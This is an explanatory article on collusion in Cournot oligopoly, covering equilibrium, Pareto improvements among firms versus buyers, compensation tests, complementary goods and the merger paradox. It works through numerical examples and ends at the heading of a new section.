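# Collusion in Cournot oligopoly: when firms gain by leaving the Nash equilibrium together

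## The Cournot model and its equilibrium

An oligopoly is a market in which a few firms sell to many buyers, so each firm's decisions affect the market price. The French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published a mathematical theory of such markets in 1838, and Daughety (2008), in *Cournot Competition*, calls it the primary workhorse for the analysis of imperfect competition. In Cournot's model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the total output determines the price. The outcome is the Cournot equilibrium, in which no firm can earn more by changing only its own output. However, all the firms would earn more if they cut output together, which economists call collusion. Much of the theory concerns how large the gain is, which firms have to take part, and whether anything keeps them from raising output again.

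Economists now state the model in the language of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The players are the firms, and each player's strategies are the quantities it could produce. A profile consists of one strategy for each player and determines each player's payoff, which here is its profit. A profile is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, if no player can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. This definition covers only changes by one player at a time, so at a Nash equilibrium several players may still be able to gain by changing their strategies together.

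Cournot reached the idea more than a century before Nash. *Some Notes on Cournot and the Bargaining Problem*, a paper from the summer of 1953, argues that Nash's equilibrium point incorporates Cournot's main contribution and that the major criticism of Cournot's equilibrium also applies to Nash's.

### Output, price and best responses

Suppose n firms make an identical product. They choose their outputs simultaneously, and every unit sells at the same market price. In the simplest version, the price falls linearly with total output Q, so price = a − bQ, and each unit costs c to make, with c below a. All the firms know these facts.

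Write q for one firm's output and R for the combined output of its rivals. The firm's profit is

q × (a − b(q + R) − c).

An extra unit brings in the price less the unit cost, but it also lowers the price on every unit the firm already sells. Expanding pays until the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives a − c − bR − 2bq = 0, and hence the firm's best response, the output that earns it most when the others' outputs are given:

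q = (a − c − bR) / 2b,

or zero if the rivals produce so much that this expression is negative. Each extra unit from the rivals takes half a unit off the best response.

In equilibrium every firm is at its best response at once. The condition above rearranges to bq = a − c − bQ, and the right-hand side is the same for every firm, so all of them produce the same amount. Putting Q = nq gives

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1)).

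Osborne's *Collusion among oligopolists* analyzes a market of two firms in which the price is 120 − Q, where Q is total output, and each unit costs 30. With five firms instead, each makes 90/6 = 15 units in equilibrium, total output is 75, the price is 45, and each firm earns 15 × 15 = 225. No firm can earn more by changing only its own output. When the other four make 60 units in total, a firm making q units earns q(30 − q), which is 225 at 15 units, 224 at 14 or 16, and 200 at 20.

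A monopolist owning all five firms would choose total output Q to maximise Q(90 − Q). It would produce 45 units and sell them at a price of 75, earning the joint-profit maximum of 2,025. If the firms split this output equally, each makes 9 units and earns 405, which is 40% less output and 80% more profit than in the Cournot equilibrium. Firms earn less in the equilibrium because each one, when deciding whether to produce an extra unit, counts the lower price on its own 15 units but ignores the lower price on the 60 that its rivals sell.

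The shortfall grows with the number of firms:

| Firms | Output of each | Total output | Price | Profit of each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 75 | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 45 | 225 | 1,125 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 39 | 81 | 729 |

Two firms acting separately earn 225 less in total than a monopoly would, and five earn 900 less. As the number of firms rises without limit, the price approaches the unit cost of 30.

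The assumption that firms choose quantities fits some markets reasonably well and others poorly. The OECD background note *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) gives some commodity markets and electricity generation as cases where firms compete mainly through how much they supply. If firms with identical goods set prices instead, each can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the rest, so the price falls to unit cost (Macmillan's textbook chapter *Oligopoly with Identical Goods*). However, Daughety cites a 1983 result by Kreps and Scheinkman in which two firms that first build capacity and then set prices end up at Cournot's quantities and price, although the result is sensitive to which buyers each firm serves when demand exceeds its capacity.

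### When there is only one equilibrium

Saying that firms earn "more than in the Cournot equilibrium" makes sense only if there is exactly one such equilibrium. This holds in the linear model, because the condition bq = a − c − bQ leaves only one possible output. Curved demand and changing unit costs require a more general argument.

*On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium* (Novshek, 1985) proved that at least one equilibrium exists if each firm's marginal revenue, the revenue it gets from one more unit, falls as the other firms' output rises. *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2014) gives a short proof that the equilibrium is unique when firms have the same cost function and finite capacity. The proof assumes smooth profit and cost functions and a version of the marginal-revenue condition. It also assumes that if a firm's marginal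 cost falls as it expands, it falls less steeply than the price does.

Under these assumptions, a firm's marginal profit, the profit on one more unit, falls when either its own output or total output rises. At an equilibrium with positive outputs, marginal profit is zero for every firm. Suppose there were two such equilibria and some firm produced more in the first. Total output would then have to be smaller in the first to keep that firm's marginal profit at zero. But with a smaller total, every other firm would also have to produce more in the first, making the total larger. This contradiction rules out a second such equilibrium.

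*Uniqueness of Cournot Equilibrium* (Gaudet and Salant, 1991) gives conditions for uniqueness that also cover a borderline case earlier results had excluded, in which a firm produces nothing although its marginal cost equals the price.

The five-firm example meets all of these conditions, but a small change would break them. Daughety mentions an airline that must advertise to enter a route and can avoid the expense by staying out. Such a fixed cost makes a firm's best response jump to zero once its rivals produce enough. Suppose each of the five firms pays a fixed cost of 300 unless it produces nothing. If all five were active, each would earn 225 before the fixed cost, which is too little to cover it. With two, three or four firms active, each active firm covers the cost, and no inactive firm could cover it by entering. There are 25 equilibria, counting each possible set of active firms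 separately, so there is no longer a single "Cournot level" of profit.

### Cournot on agreement

*Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* describes two owners of mineral springs whose water is identical and costs nothing to produce. One owner fixes an output, the other chooses the best reply, the first replies to that, and so on, until the outputs settle where the two best-response curves cross. With two firms and the running example's demand and cost, if the first firm starts at 45, the second replies with 22.5. The first then moves to 33.75, the second moves to 28.125, and both approach 30. Cournot called the equilibrium stable in the sense that an owner who strays from it returns through a series of shrinking reactions.

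Adjustment is less certain to reach equilibrium with more firms. If five firms each start at 14 units and all respond at once to one another's last outputs, they go to 17, then 11, then 23, and never settle at 15. They do settle there if they respond one at a time. Daughety notes that using such a process to justify a one-shot equilibrium has drawn substantial criticism. The modern definition doesn't need the process and requires only that no firm can gain by changing its output alone.

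Cournot knew that his result depended on the owners' acting separately. He called that restriction "very essential", because if they came to an agreement the buyers would face the same price as under a monopoly. In section 44 he set the two cases side by side. With D for total sales, p for the price and dD/dp for the change in sales as the price rises, the separate owners end up where

D + 2p(dD/dp) = 0,

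and owners with an understanding where

D + p(dD/dp) = 0.

The second equation gives a higher price and a larger income for each owner. Cournot then asked why the two owners do not settle on that price without an agreement.

Cournot answered that once one owner has fixed output at half the monopoly level, the other can change his own output "with a temporary benefit". (Cournot wrote that the change could be upward or downward, but in his model only an increase pays.) The first owner then adopts a new output, which hurts the second, and their successive reactions carry both further and further from the joint maximum. Magnan de Bornier (1992) points out in *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”* that these reactions end at the Cournot equilibrium. Cournot therefore concluded that the arrangement best for both owners is "not one of stable equilibrium" and "can only be maintained by means of a formal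 engagement". He added that people are not free from error and lack of forethought, just as physical bodies are not perfectly rigid.

The passage combines two points that later economists separated. The first is that the joint maximum is not a Nash equilibrium, because an owner can benefit temporarily by raising his output. As Osborne puts it, each firm has a private incentive to cheat. The second, in the remark about forethought, is that on Cournot's account this owner has made a mistake and ends up worse off, so an owner who foresaw the whole sequence would have a reason to leave his output alone. Cournot did not pursue the possibility that this foresight might replace a contract, nor did he explain who would enforce the formal engagement.

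The mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who reviewed the book in 1883, thought Cournot had dismissed agreement too quickly. He observed that the two owners had a mutual interest in associating, or at least in setting a common price. Magnan de Bornier interprets Bertrand as arguing that only this joint outcome could be an equilibrium. He also credits the price-setting model now named after Bertrand more to an 1898 essay by the economist Irving Fisher and to writers of the following decades than to Bertrand.

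### Explicit and tacit collusion

Cournot's "formal engagement" is one way to keep output down, but economists define collusion more broadly, by its result. According to the OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects (e.g. through Press Announcements)* (2012), the term covers any coordination that aims to raise the price above the non-collusive equilibrium, which is the Cournot equilibrium when firms compete on output. Firms can collude without maximizing their joint profit. If the five firms each limited output to 12 units, the price would be 60 and each would earn 360, compared with 225 at the Cournot equilibrium and 405 at the joint maximum.

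Explicit collusion rests on an agreement. The economist Joseph Harrington, in his lecture slides *Tacit Collusion* (2021), lists two forms it can take: an express invitation to collude followed by an express acceptance, or an express exchange of intentions about price or supply. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, describes an example from 2016 in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

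The meaning of tacit collusion is less settled. Harrington applies the term to all collusion that is not explicit, including cases where firms communicate without quite stating their intentions. De Bijl, chief economist of the Dutch competition authority, reserves it in *Misconceptions about tacit collusion* for collusion without agreement or communication. His example is two ice cream sellers on a beach who set their prices each morning and watch each other all day. Either could win customers by undercutting, but each expects the other to cut as well the next morning, so both may keep their prices high. The narrower meaning is more useful in Cournot's setting because it isolates the case he passed over, in which firms restrict output solely because of how they expect rivals to react.

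Explicit and tacit collusion can lead to the same price for buyers, but competition law almost everywhere condemns explicit price-fixing, while firms that merely take account of one another's likely reactions generally break no rule. The OECD paper suggests that firms normally form an explicit cartel only where the market cannot sustain tacit collusion, since an agreement can coordinate more firms at a higher price but leaves evidence. In Britain the main prohibition applies only to an agreement or a "concerted practice" between firms. The CMA may also be able to act through a market investigation, without establishing whether firms had an understanding or, if they did, whether it was tacit or explicit.

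## Pareto optimality and whose gains are counted

When the five firms in the running example cut output from 15 units each to 9, each firm's profit rises from 225 to 405, and the price buyers pay rises from 45 to 75. Whether this is an improvement depends on who is counted. The usual standard goes back to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Some writers apply it to the firms alone and others to firms and buyers together, often without saying which.

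### Definitions

A change is a Pareto improvement for a group if it leaves no member worse off and at least one member better off. In a 1942 paper on the foundations of welfare economics, Oskar Lange expressed this idea with lists of numbers, where one list is greater than another if at least one entry is greater and none is less. When the five firms produce 14 units each, they each earn 280, so their list of profits is greater than the equilibrium list of five 225s. If one firm earned 2,025 and the other four nothing, total profit would be much higher, but neither that list nor the equilibrium list would be greater than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* describes "Pareto superior to" as an incomplete relation, meaning that it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

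An outcome is strongly Pareto optimal for a group if no available change is a Pareto improvement for that group. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no available change makes every member better off. Suppose two firms can choose only between an outcome that pays each of them 5 and one that pays the first 5 and the second 8. The first outcome is weakly optimal, because switching would not benefit the first firm, but it is not strongly optimal. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) points out that some games have an equilibrium that is weakly optimal for every group of players but none that is strongly optimal for every group. The five Cournot firms can shift profit among themselves by shifting output, so for them weak and strong optimality coincide.

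*Oligopoly Game Stabilisation Through Multilayer Congestion Dynamics* (Willis and Punzo, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a profile is optimal only if every other profile leaves someone worse off. If each player earns the same in two different profiles, neither is optimal under this definition, though both could be under the usual one. The difference doesn't matter in the running example, because only one set of outputs produces any given division of the maximum profit.

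All of these definitions are relative to a group. *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey, 1983) makes the group explicit by defining efficiency for any set of players while everyone outside the set keeps the same strategy. A Nash equilibrium is then a profile that is efficient for every set of one player.

### Why all the firms can gain

At the Cournot equilibrium, each firm's output maximizes its profit given its rivals' output, so a small change in its own output has almost no effect on its profit. A small cut by its rivals increases its profit because the firm can sell the same output at a higher price. If all the firms cut output slightly together, each gains more from the others' cuts than it loses from its own.

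To prove this, suppose that n firms each produce q units and that the price falls by b for each extra unit. Let every firm cut its output by a small amount ε. Ignoring terms in ε², the change in one firm's profit is

−ε × (marginal profit from its own output) + (n − 1)bqε.

At the equilibrium, marginal profit is zero, so the first term disappears. The second is positive whenever there are at least two firms. A small enough joint cut therefore raises every firm's profit, so the equilibrium is not even weakly Pareto optimal among the firms. The same argument works with curved demand and unequal costs, provided profits are smooth and all firms produce something.

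In the running example the exact profit after a cut of ε is

(15 − ε)(15 + 5ε) = 225 + 60ε − 5ε².

If each firm cuts its output by one unit, each earns a profit of 280. A firm's own cut costs it 1, but its rivals' combined cut of four units raises the price by 4, which adds 56 on the 14 units it still sells. Profit peaks at a cut of 6 units each, which is the joint maximum, and falls back to 225 at a cut of 12, when each firm makes 3 units. Every equal cut between 0 and 12 units is a Pareto improvement among the firms.

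Both firms can gain without cutting output equally. Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, draws the two-firm case with isoprofit curves, each of which joins the pairs of outputs that give a firm the same profit. The two curves through the equilibrium enclose a lens-shaped area in which both firms earn more than at the equilibrium. In the running example, the lens runs from the equilibrium, at 30 units each, to 15 units each, where both firms again earn 900.

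Dubey showed that this kind of inefficiency is typical of games with smooth payoffs. In his simplest example, one player chooses the horizontal position of a point in a square and the other chooses its vertical position. Each has a favourite point and loses the square of the distance from it. If the favourites are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), the first player chooses 0.2 and the second 0.8, and each loses 0.36. At the midpoint, each would lose only 0.18. Dubey proved that, for almost all smooth payoff functions, a Nash equilibrium can be efficient only if at least one player is at a corner of its set of strategies. "Almost all" here means that an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can remove any exception.

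A Cournot equilibrium can be Pareto optimal among the firms when one of them is at a corner, producing nothing. Suppose one firm has a unit cost of 30 and a second has a unit cost of 80. The first produces the monopoly output of 45, and the second stays out because the price is only 75. Any change in either output would lower the first firm's profit, so the equilibrium is Pareto optimal among the firms.

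The proof depends on starting from the equilibrium. Willis and Punzo, who study sellers dividing a fixed output among several markets, argue that players starting away from equilibrium can all gain by cooperating. They observe that each player could then gain from some small change of its own, and infer that all would gain if they made these changes together. This does not follow in general. If the five Cournot firms start at 9 units each, any one of them could raise its profit from 405 to 440 by making a tenth unit alone, but if all five did so, each would earn 400.

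### Optimum, joint maximum and improvement

An outcome can be a Pareto optimum among the firms without being an improvement on the equilibrium. In the running example, the optima are all the profiles with a total output of 45. At any other total, the firms could move to 45 while keeping their market shares, and every firm that produces anything would earn more. In one of these optima, a single firm makes all 45 units and earns the maximum joint profit of 2,025, but the other four firms each lose the 225 they earned in equilibrium. For an optimum to be an improvement on the equilibrium, each firm must make at least 5 of the 45 units. Conversely, 14 units each is an improvement but not an optimum, because the firms can all gain by cutting further.

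Maximising joint profit is also a stronger condition than Pareto optimality. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a chapter on strategic games, shows the difference with a prisoner's dilemma. The two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. This last outcome is Pareto optimal because any change would hurt the defector, but its total payoff of 3 is less than the 4 from mutual cooperation.

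This distinction does not show up when firms are identical and have constant unit costs, because all their Pareto optima have the same total profit. To see it, suppose two firms have unit costs of 30 and 45, and the price is still 120 minus total output. Their best responses are (90 − q₂)/2 and (75 − q₁)/2, so in equilibrium the first firm makes 35 units and the second makes 20. The price is 65, and the profits are 1,225 and 400.

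To maximise joint profit, the first firm should make 45 units and the second none, since each unit costs 15 less to make at the first firm. Profits are then 2,025 and 0. The total rises by 400, but the second firm loses all its profit. Most of the gain comes from cheaper production. Shifting the second firm's 20 units to the first would save 300 even if total output stayed at 55, and cutting the total to 45 adds another 100.

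Cournot had noticed the same difference in costs. He wrote that a single owner would run the cheapest plants and leave the others idle if necessary, while the least favoured competitor keeps his works open as long as they yield any profit. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) similarly describes collusion between unequal firms as, in effect, an agreement that the inefficient ones will stop producing.

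The second firm would agree to this only if the first paid it at least 400, and the first would pay at most 800. Any payment between those figures makes both better off, and bargaining determines the exact amount. Currarini and Marini call a division of the joint profit an imputation if it gives each firm at least what it could get on its own. When such payments are possible, only the joint maximum is Pareto optimal, because the firms could move to it from any other outcome and share the extra profit.

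Without payments between them, the firms can still both gain, though by less. If the first makes 28.8 units and the second 13.2, the price is 78 and the profits are about 1,382 and 435.6. No other pair of outputs gives one firm more profit without giving the other less, so this pair is a Pareto optimum as well as an improvement on the equilibrium, even though the total profit is 207 below the joint maximum. It is no longer an optimum if the firms can take turns, because with the first alone in the market 69% of the time and the second alone for the rest, their average profits would both be higher, at about 1,397 and 435.9.

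How much profit firms lose by acting separately depends on their number, their costs and the shape of demand. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012), in *Profit Loss in Cournot Oligopolies*, proved that with N firms and a straight-line demand curve, Cournot profits are at least 4/(N + 3) of the joint maximum, assuming that no firm's marginal cost falls as its output rises. For two firms the minimum is 80%. The pair with costs of 30 and 45 earns 80.2%, and raising the second cost to 48 lowers its share to exactly 80%. The five identical firms earn 56% of the joint maximum, against a minimum of 50%. The minimum can be lower when demand is curved. If price falls with the logarithm of output, their lower bound for two firms is only about 51%. Tsitsiklis and Xu suggest that regulators could use such bounds to decide where to watch for collusion, since firms already close to the maximum have little to gain from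 it.

### Counting the buyers

*Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* defines "social welfare" as the sum of the players' payoffs, a common usage in game theory. The players in Cournot's game are the firms, so the "social optimum" in this sense is the cartel outcome. The chapter adds that this outcome is not desirable, because the analysis omitted the customers.

The same chapter analyses people sharing a common resource, such as a lake they fish in. Each chooses what fraction to use, and the benefit per unit falls as total use rises. Apart from the units, the payoffs are those of the linear Cournot model, and five users acting separately get 56% of the maximum total payoff, as five Cournot firms do. If the users are the only people affected, agreeing to use less can be a Pareto improvement for everyone. The Cournot firms' agreement differs only because their customers pay the higher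 price.

Economists measure the effect on buyers by consumer surplus, which is the most that buyers would have paid for what they bought minus what they did pay. When the price is 120 − Q, consumer surplus is Q²/2. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the firms' profits.

| Outcome | Total output | Price | Profits | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equal to unit cost | 90 | 30 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
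| Cournot equilibrium | 75 | 45 | 1,125 | 2,812.5 | 3,937.5 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 45 | 75 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |

When the five firms move from the equilibrium to the joint maximum, they gain 900 and their buyers lose 1,800. The buyers pay 30 more on each of the 45 units they still buy, which transfers 1,350 to the firms, and they lose 450 of surplus on the 30 units they no longer buy. The firms also lose the 450 of profit they made on those 30 units, so their net gain is 900. Total surplus falls by 900, which is what the 30 units were worth to buyers beyond their cost of production. Because the buyers lose, the move is a Pareto improvement only if the firms alone are counted.

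The equilibrium is not Pareto optimal for society either. Osborne notes that the price exceeds marginal cost there, as it does under monopoly. One more unit would cost 30 to make and be worth almost 45 to some buyer, so a private sale at 40 would benefit both sides if the price of the other units stayed the same. The firms alone could gain by producing less, but once buyers are included, the remaining gains come from producing more.

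*Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (2012) compares total surplus at the Cournot equilibrium and under full collusion with the highest possible level. In the running example, total surplus is 97% of that level at the Cournot equilibrium and 75% under full collusion. The split between buyers and firms depends heavily on the demand curve. *Surplus sharing in Cournot oligopoly* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2022) works out which combinations of buyer and firm surplus are possible for identical firms with constant unit costs. For such firms, however, cutting output below the Cournot level always reduces total surplus, because every lost unit was worth more to its buyer than it cost to make.

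### Could the winners repay the losers?

Few policies are Pareto improvements for a whole society, since almost every change hurts somebody. Feldman, writing on compensation tests, explains why this was a serious difficulty for economists who thought one person's satisfaction could not be measured against another's. Without such comparisons, it is hard to weigh the winners' gains against the losers' losses.

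The Kaldor–Hicks test grew out of a dispute over Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had protected domestic grain producers. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts that Roy Harrod thought the community's gain could be said to exceed the landlords' losses only if everyone affected counted equally in some sense. Lionel Robbins had held that economists were not entitled to assume this. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that they did not need to, because a change is an improvement if the winners could more than compensate the losers. John Hicks built on Kaldor's answer the same year.

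The five firms' move to the joint maximum fails the test. If they gave buyers their entire gain of 900, buyers would still be 900 worse off than at the equilibrium. Buyers could instead pay the firms 900 to stay at the equilibrium and be 900 better off than under collusion. Lowering the price from its equilibrium level to 30 would pass the test, because buyers would gain 1,237.5 and firms would lose 1,125.

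In this form the test amounts to checking whether total surplus rises. It counts a unit of money equally whoever receives it, and it does not require anyone to pay compensation. Some economists have traced the idea to an article Pareto published in 1894, but Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) found that he argued there that compensation should count only if someone actually pays it.

Pareto's condition matters when costs are unequal, because collusion can then pass the Kaldor–Hicks test. With unit costs of 30 and 45, moving to the joint maximum saves 300 in production costs but loses 400 of surplus on the 10 units no longer made, so total surplus falls by 100. If the second firm's unit cost is 60 instead, it makes 10 units in equilibrium and the first firm makes 40. Moving to the joint maximum again saves 300, but output falls by only 5 units, which loses 212.5 of surplus. The firms together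 gain 325, the buyers lose 237.5, and total surplus rises by 87.5. With this demand curve, total surplus is higher at the joint maximum whenever the second firm's unit cost is between about 50.5 and 75. The buyers are still worse off unless the firms compensate them, which a cartel has no reason to do.

Conversely, Daughety's *Cournot Competition* shows that a high-cost firm's entry can lower total surplus even though it lowers the price. Some of the entrant's output replaces units that the established firm would have made more cheaply, and the added production cost can outweigh the benefit of the extra output. *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* cites a 2008 finding by Corchón that, for one family of demand curves, the loss of surplus is greatest when one efficient firm shares the market with infinitely many inefficient ones.

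### Copper, zinc and brass

Cournot also described a case in which sellers who join forces benefit their buyers. In chapter IX of his book, one monopolist sells copper and another sells zinc. He assumed that the metals are used only to make brass, and that producing and combining them costs nothing. Each seller sets the price of its own metal, and the price of brass is the cost of the copper and zinc in it.

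Suppose a unit of brass takes one unit each of copper and zinc, and buyers want 120 − p units of brass at price p. If zinc costs z, the copper seller earns x(120 − x − z) by charging x. These earnings are greatest when x = (120 − z)/2. The zinc seller faces the same problem, so both charge 40. Brass then costs 80, buyers take 40 units, and each seller earns 1,600. If the two sellers set their prices together, they maximise their total revenue, p(120 − p), at a brass price of 60. Buyers then take 60 units, and each seller earns 1,800 if they split the revenue equally.

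| | Price of brass | Units sold | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pricing | 80 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Joint pricing | 60 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 5,400 |

Both buyers and sellers gain, but buyers gain more, and nobody needs compensation. Cournot wrote that an association of monopolists "will also work for the interest of consumers" in this case, which he called the exact opposite of what happens with competing producers.

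The result reverses because the two sellers' products are complements, goods that people use together. If the copper seller raises its price by 1, brass sales fall by one unit, which costs the zinc seller 40. The copper seller ignores this loss when it sets its price alone, but sellers who set prices together take it into account and charge less. When firms sell the same product, each one ignores the loss that its extra output causes the others, so firms that take this loss into account produce less and the price rises.

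Cournot found that the price under separate ownership rises with the number of components. If brass were made from five metals instead of two, and demand were the same, it would cost 100 if five monopolists priced separately and still 60 if they priced together. He did not extend this result to metals that also have other uses, because the equations became too complicated for him to draw general conclusions.

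## Which groups of firms gain by cutting output together

All five firms in the running example gain if they all cut output, but an agreement often covers only part of an industry. Suppose that s of the n firms form a coalition and maximise their joint profit, while each of the n − s outsiders maximises its own. Assume for now that the members keep to the agreed output and share the profit equally. Whether they gain then depends mainly on how the outsiders respond. Any two or more firms can gain by cutting together if the outsiders keep producing their Cournot outputs, but most coalitions lose if the outsiders adjust.

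Much of the research on this question is about mergers, which are closely related to cartels. Currarini and Marini note that a cartel whose members sign a binding agreement on output has the same effect as a merger that saves no costs.

### If outsiders keep their outputs

Write q* for each firm's Cournot output, (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), so that each firm's equilibrium profit is bq*². The outsiders together produce (n − s)q*. If the coalition produces S in total, the margin between price and unit cost is

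a − c − b(n − s)q* − bS = b((s + 1)q* − S),

because a − c equals b(n + 1)q*. The coalition's profit is S times this margin. It is greatest when S = (s + 1)q*/2, which gives a joint profit of b(s + 1)²q*²/4. Dividing by s, each member earns

(s + 1)²/(4s)

times its equilibrium profit. The numerator exceeds the denominator by (s − 1)², so every coalition of two or more firms gains. The number of outsiders doesn't matter: two firms raise their profits by an eighth whether the industry has three firms or thirty.

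Outsiders gain more than members because they earn the higher margin without cutting their own output. The coalition's cut multiplies the margin by (s + 1)/2, but each member sells only (s + 1)/(2s) of its old output. If three of the five firms in the running example join, they cut their combined output from 45 units to 30, and the price rises from 45 to 60. Each member sells 10 units and earns 300, while each outsider sells 15 and earns 450.

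This calculation fits an agreement that outsiders don't know about, or a market in which they have already committed to an output, as farmers have after planting. It would soon stop describing the market if outsiders could respond. When the three members make 30 units in total, each outsider faces 45 units from the other firms, and its best response is to make 22.5. If both outsiders move to that output at once, the price drops back to 45 and each member earns only 150. The coalition's best response is then to cut its total output again, to 22.5 units. The price settles at 52.5, and neither the coalition nor the outsiders want to change output again. Each member earns 300 at first, then 150, and about 169 from then on, compared with 225 if the three had never combined.

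### If outsiders adjust

The end of that sequence is itself a Cournot equilibrium, in which the coalition acts as a single firm. There are then n − s + 1 independent sellers, so replacing n with n − s + 1 in the usual formula gives the coalition's joint profit:

(a − c)²/(b(n − s + 2)²).

Each outsider earns as much as the whole coalition because, with constant unit costs, every independent seller produces the same output. The table gives the price and the profit per firm in the running example, with profits rounded to whole numbers.

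| Firms in the coalition | Price, outsiders fixed | Each member | Each outsider | Price, outsiders adjust | Each member | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | – | 225 | 45 | – | 225 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 253 | 338 | 48 | 162 | 324 |
| 3 | 60 | 300 | 450 | 52.5 | 169 | 506 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 352 | 563 | 60 | 225 | 900 |
| 5 | 75 | 405 | – | 75 | 405 | – |

When firms outside the group adjust their output, two or three firms lose by combining and four break even. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) drew attention to this implication of the Cournot model, which economists now call the merger paradox.

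To find how many firms have to join, write k for the number of outsiders, so that n = s + k. The coalition gains if its joint profit exceeds s times the original profit of one firm, which requires

(s + k + 1)² > s(k + 2)².

Taking square roots and moving everything to one side gives

(√s − 1)(√s − 1 − k) > 0.

For a coalition of two or more, the first factor is positive, so the condition is s > (k + 1)². A coalition facing one outsider therefore gains only if it has more than 4 members. With two outsiders it needs more than 9, and with three it needs more than 16.

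A coalition facing k outsiders breaks even when it has exactly (k + 1)² members. That is 4/5 of the firms with one outsider, 9/11 with two and 16/19 with three, and the share keeps rising as k increases. A coalition that leaves anyone out therefore needs at least 80% of the firms to avoid a loss and more than 80% to gain. The 80% minimum occurs in the five-firm market of the running example. In a market of five firms or fewer, only an agreement among all the firms increases their profits.

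The required share of firms is higher in larger markets. *Resolving the Merger Paradox* (Milenković, 2025) analyzes a market of 24 identical firms, where 21 have to join before the coalition gains. If only two firms combine, their joint profit falls from 2,304 to 1,250. The loss grows with each new member up to 15 firms, which together lose about 11,330 of the 17,280 they had been earning. Beyond 15 firms, the loss shrinks.

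### Why small coalitions lose

Firms can lose by coordinating, even though a coalition could tell its members to go on producing what they produced before. If three of the five firms did this, the outsiders would have no reason to change their output either, and every firm would still earn 225. But the coalition would not want to stick to this plan. With the outsiders at 15 units each, it could raise its profit by cutting its total output from 45 units to 30. Outsiders who know that the three firms have combined expect a cut, so they produce more.

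The outsiders' expansion offsets most of the coalition's cut. If k outsiders all respond to a coalition output of S, each produces ((a − c)/b − S)/(k + 1). For every unit the coalition withholds, the outsiders together add k/(k + 1) of a unit, so the price rises by only 1/(k + 1) as much as it would if their output stayed fixed. The three-firm coalition withholds 22.5 units, and the two outsiders replace 15 of them. The coalition's sales halve, from 45 units to 22.5, while its margin rises by only half, from 15 to 22.5.

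Heywood and McGinty (2008), in *Leading and Merging*, attribute the loss partly to this expansion and partly to losing "a seat at the table". Before they combine, the three firms are three of five equal sellers and earn 60% of the industry's profit of 1,125. Afterwards they are one of three equal sellers, so they earn only a third of the industry's profit, which has risen to about 1,519.

In *Losses Due to Merger*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Cave (1980) responded to an early version of Salant and colleagues' work by arguing that the result also holds under most solution concepts other than Nash equilibrium. One of Cave's examples uses Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Three people bargaining over how to divide a dollar get a third each. If two of them bargain as a bloc, there are only two parties,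 so the bloc gets half and each of its members gets a quarter.

Another of Cave's examples is closer to the Cournot case. Two of the three players in a game earn 2 each in equilibrium. If they act as one player, they can switch to moves that would earn them 3 each if the third player didn't change its own. But those moves give the third player a reason to switch too, and the pair ends up with nothing. Cave's explanation was that "greater power lead to greater greed".

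Salant and colleagues attributed the losses to treating the market's structure as given rather than chosen by the firms. Firms that foresee a loss have no reason to combine, and Milenković cites Farrell and Shapiro, who argued in 1990 that firms would not propose unprofitable mergers. If so, the 80% result is mainly a prediction about which coalitions will form. There is also a free-rider problem. In the running example, the one firm outside a coalition of four earns 900, more than twice what it would earn in a coalition of five. Whether this makes the coalition unstable depends on how the other firms would respond if a member left.

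### The shape of demand

The 80% figure depends on a straight-line demand curve. *Horizontal mergers and successive oligopoly* (Ziss, 2004) cites three papers from the early 1990s showing that, with constant unit costs and fairly general demand, a merger that reduces output and saves no costs can be profitable only if it includes more than half the firms, and even that may not be enough.

The threshold depends on the shape of the demand curve. Suppose buyers always spend the same total amount K, so that price equals K/Q. With n identical firms, each earns K/n² in equilibrium. A coalition of s firms that leaves k outsiders has a joint profit of K/(k + 1)², which is more than its members earned before if s > k². Two firms out of three therefore gain by combining, although they would lose with straight-line demand. If four firms out of five combine, each member's profit rises from K/25 to K/16,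 but three out of five would lose slightly.

*Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* presents a demand curve for which any group of merging firms gains, even without cost savings. According to the paper, the 50% threshold comes from strong restrictions that earlier work placed on demand. The 80% and 50% figures therefore apply to particular families of demand curves. More generally, outsiders' responses can make a joint cut unprofitable.

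Ziss extended the result to manufacturers who sell through independent retailers, with firms competing in quantities at both stages. When the curvature of demand is constant, as it is for linear demand, a merger at either stage is profitable in exactly the same cases as in an ordinary Cournot market with the same number of firms.

### Cost savings and rising marginal costs

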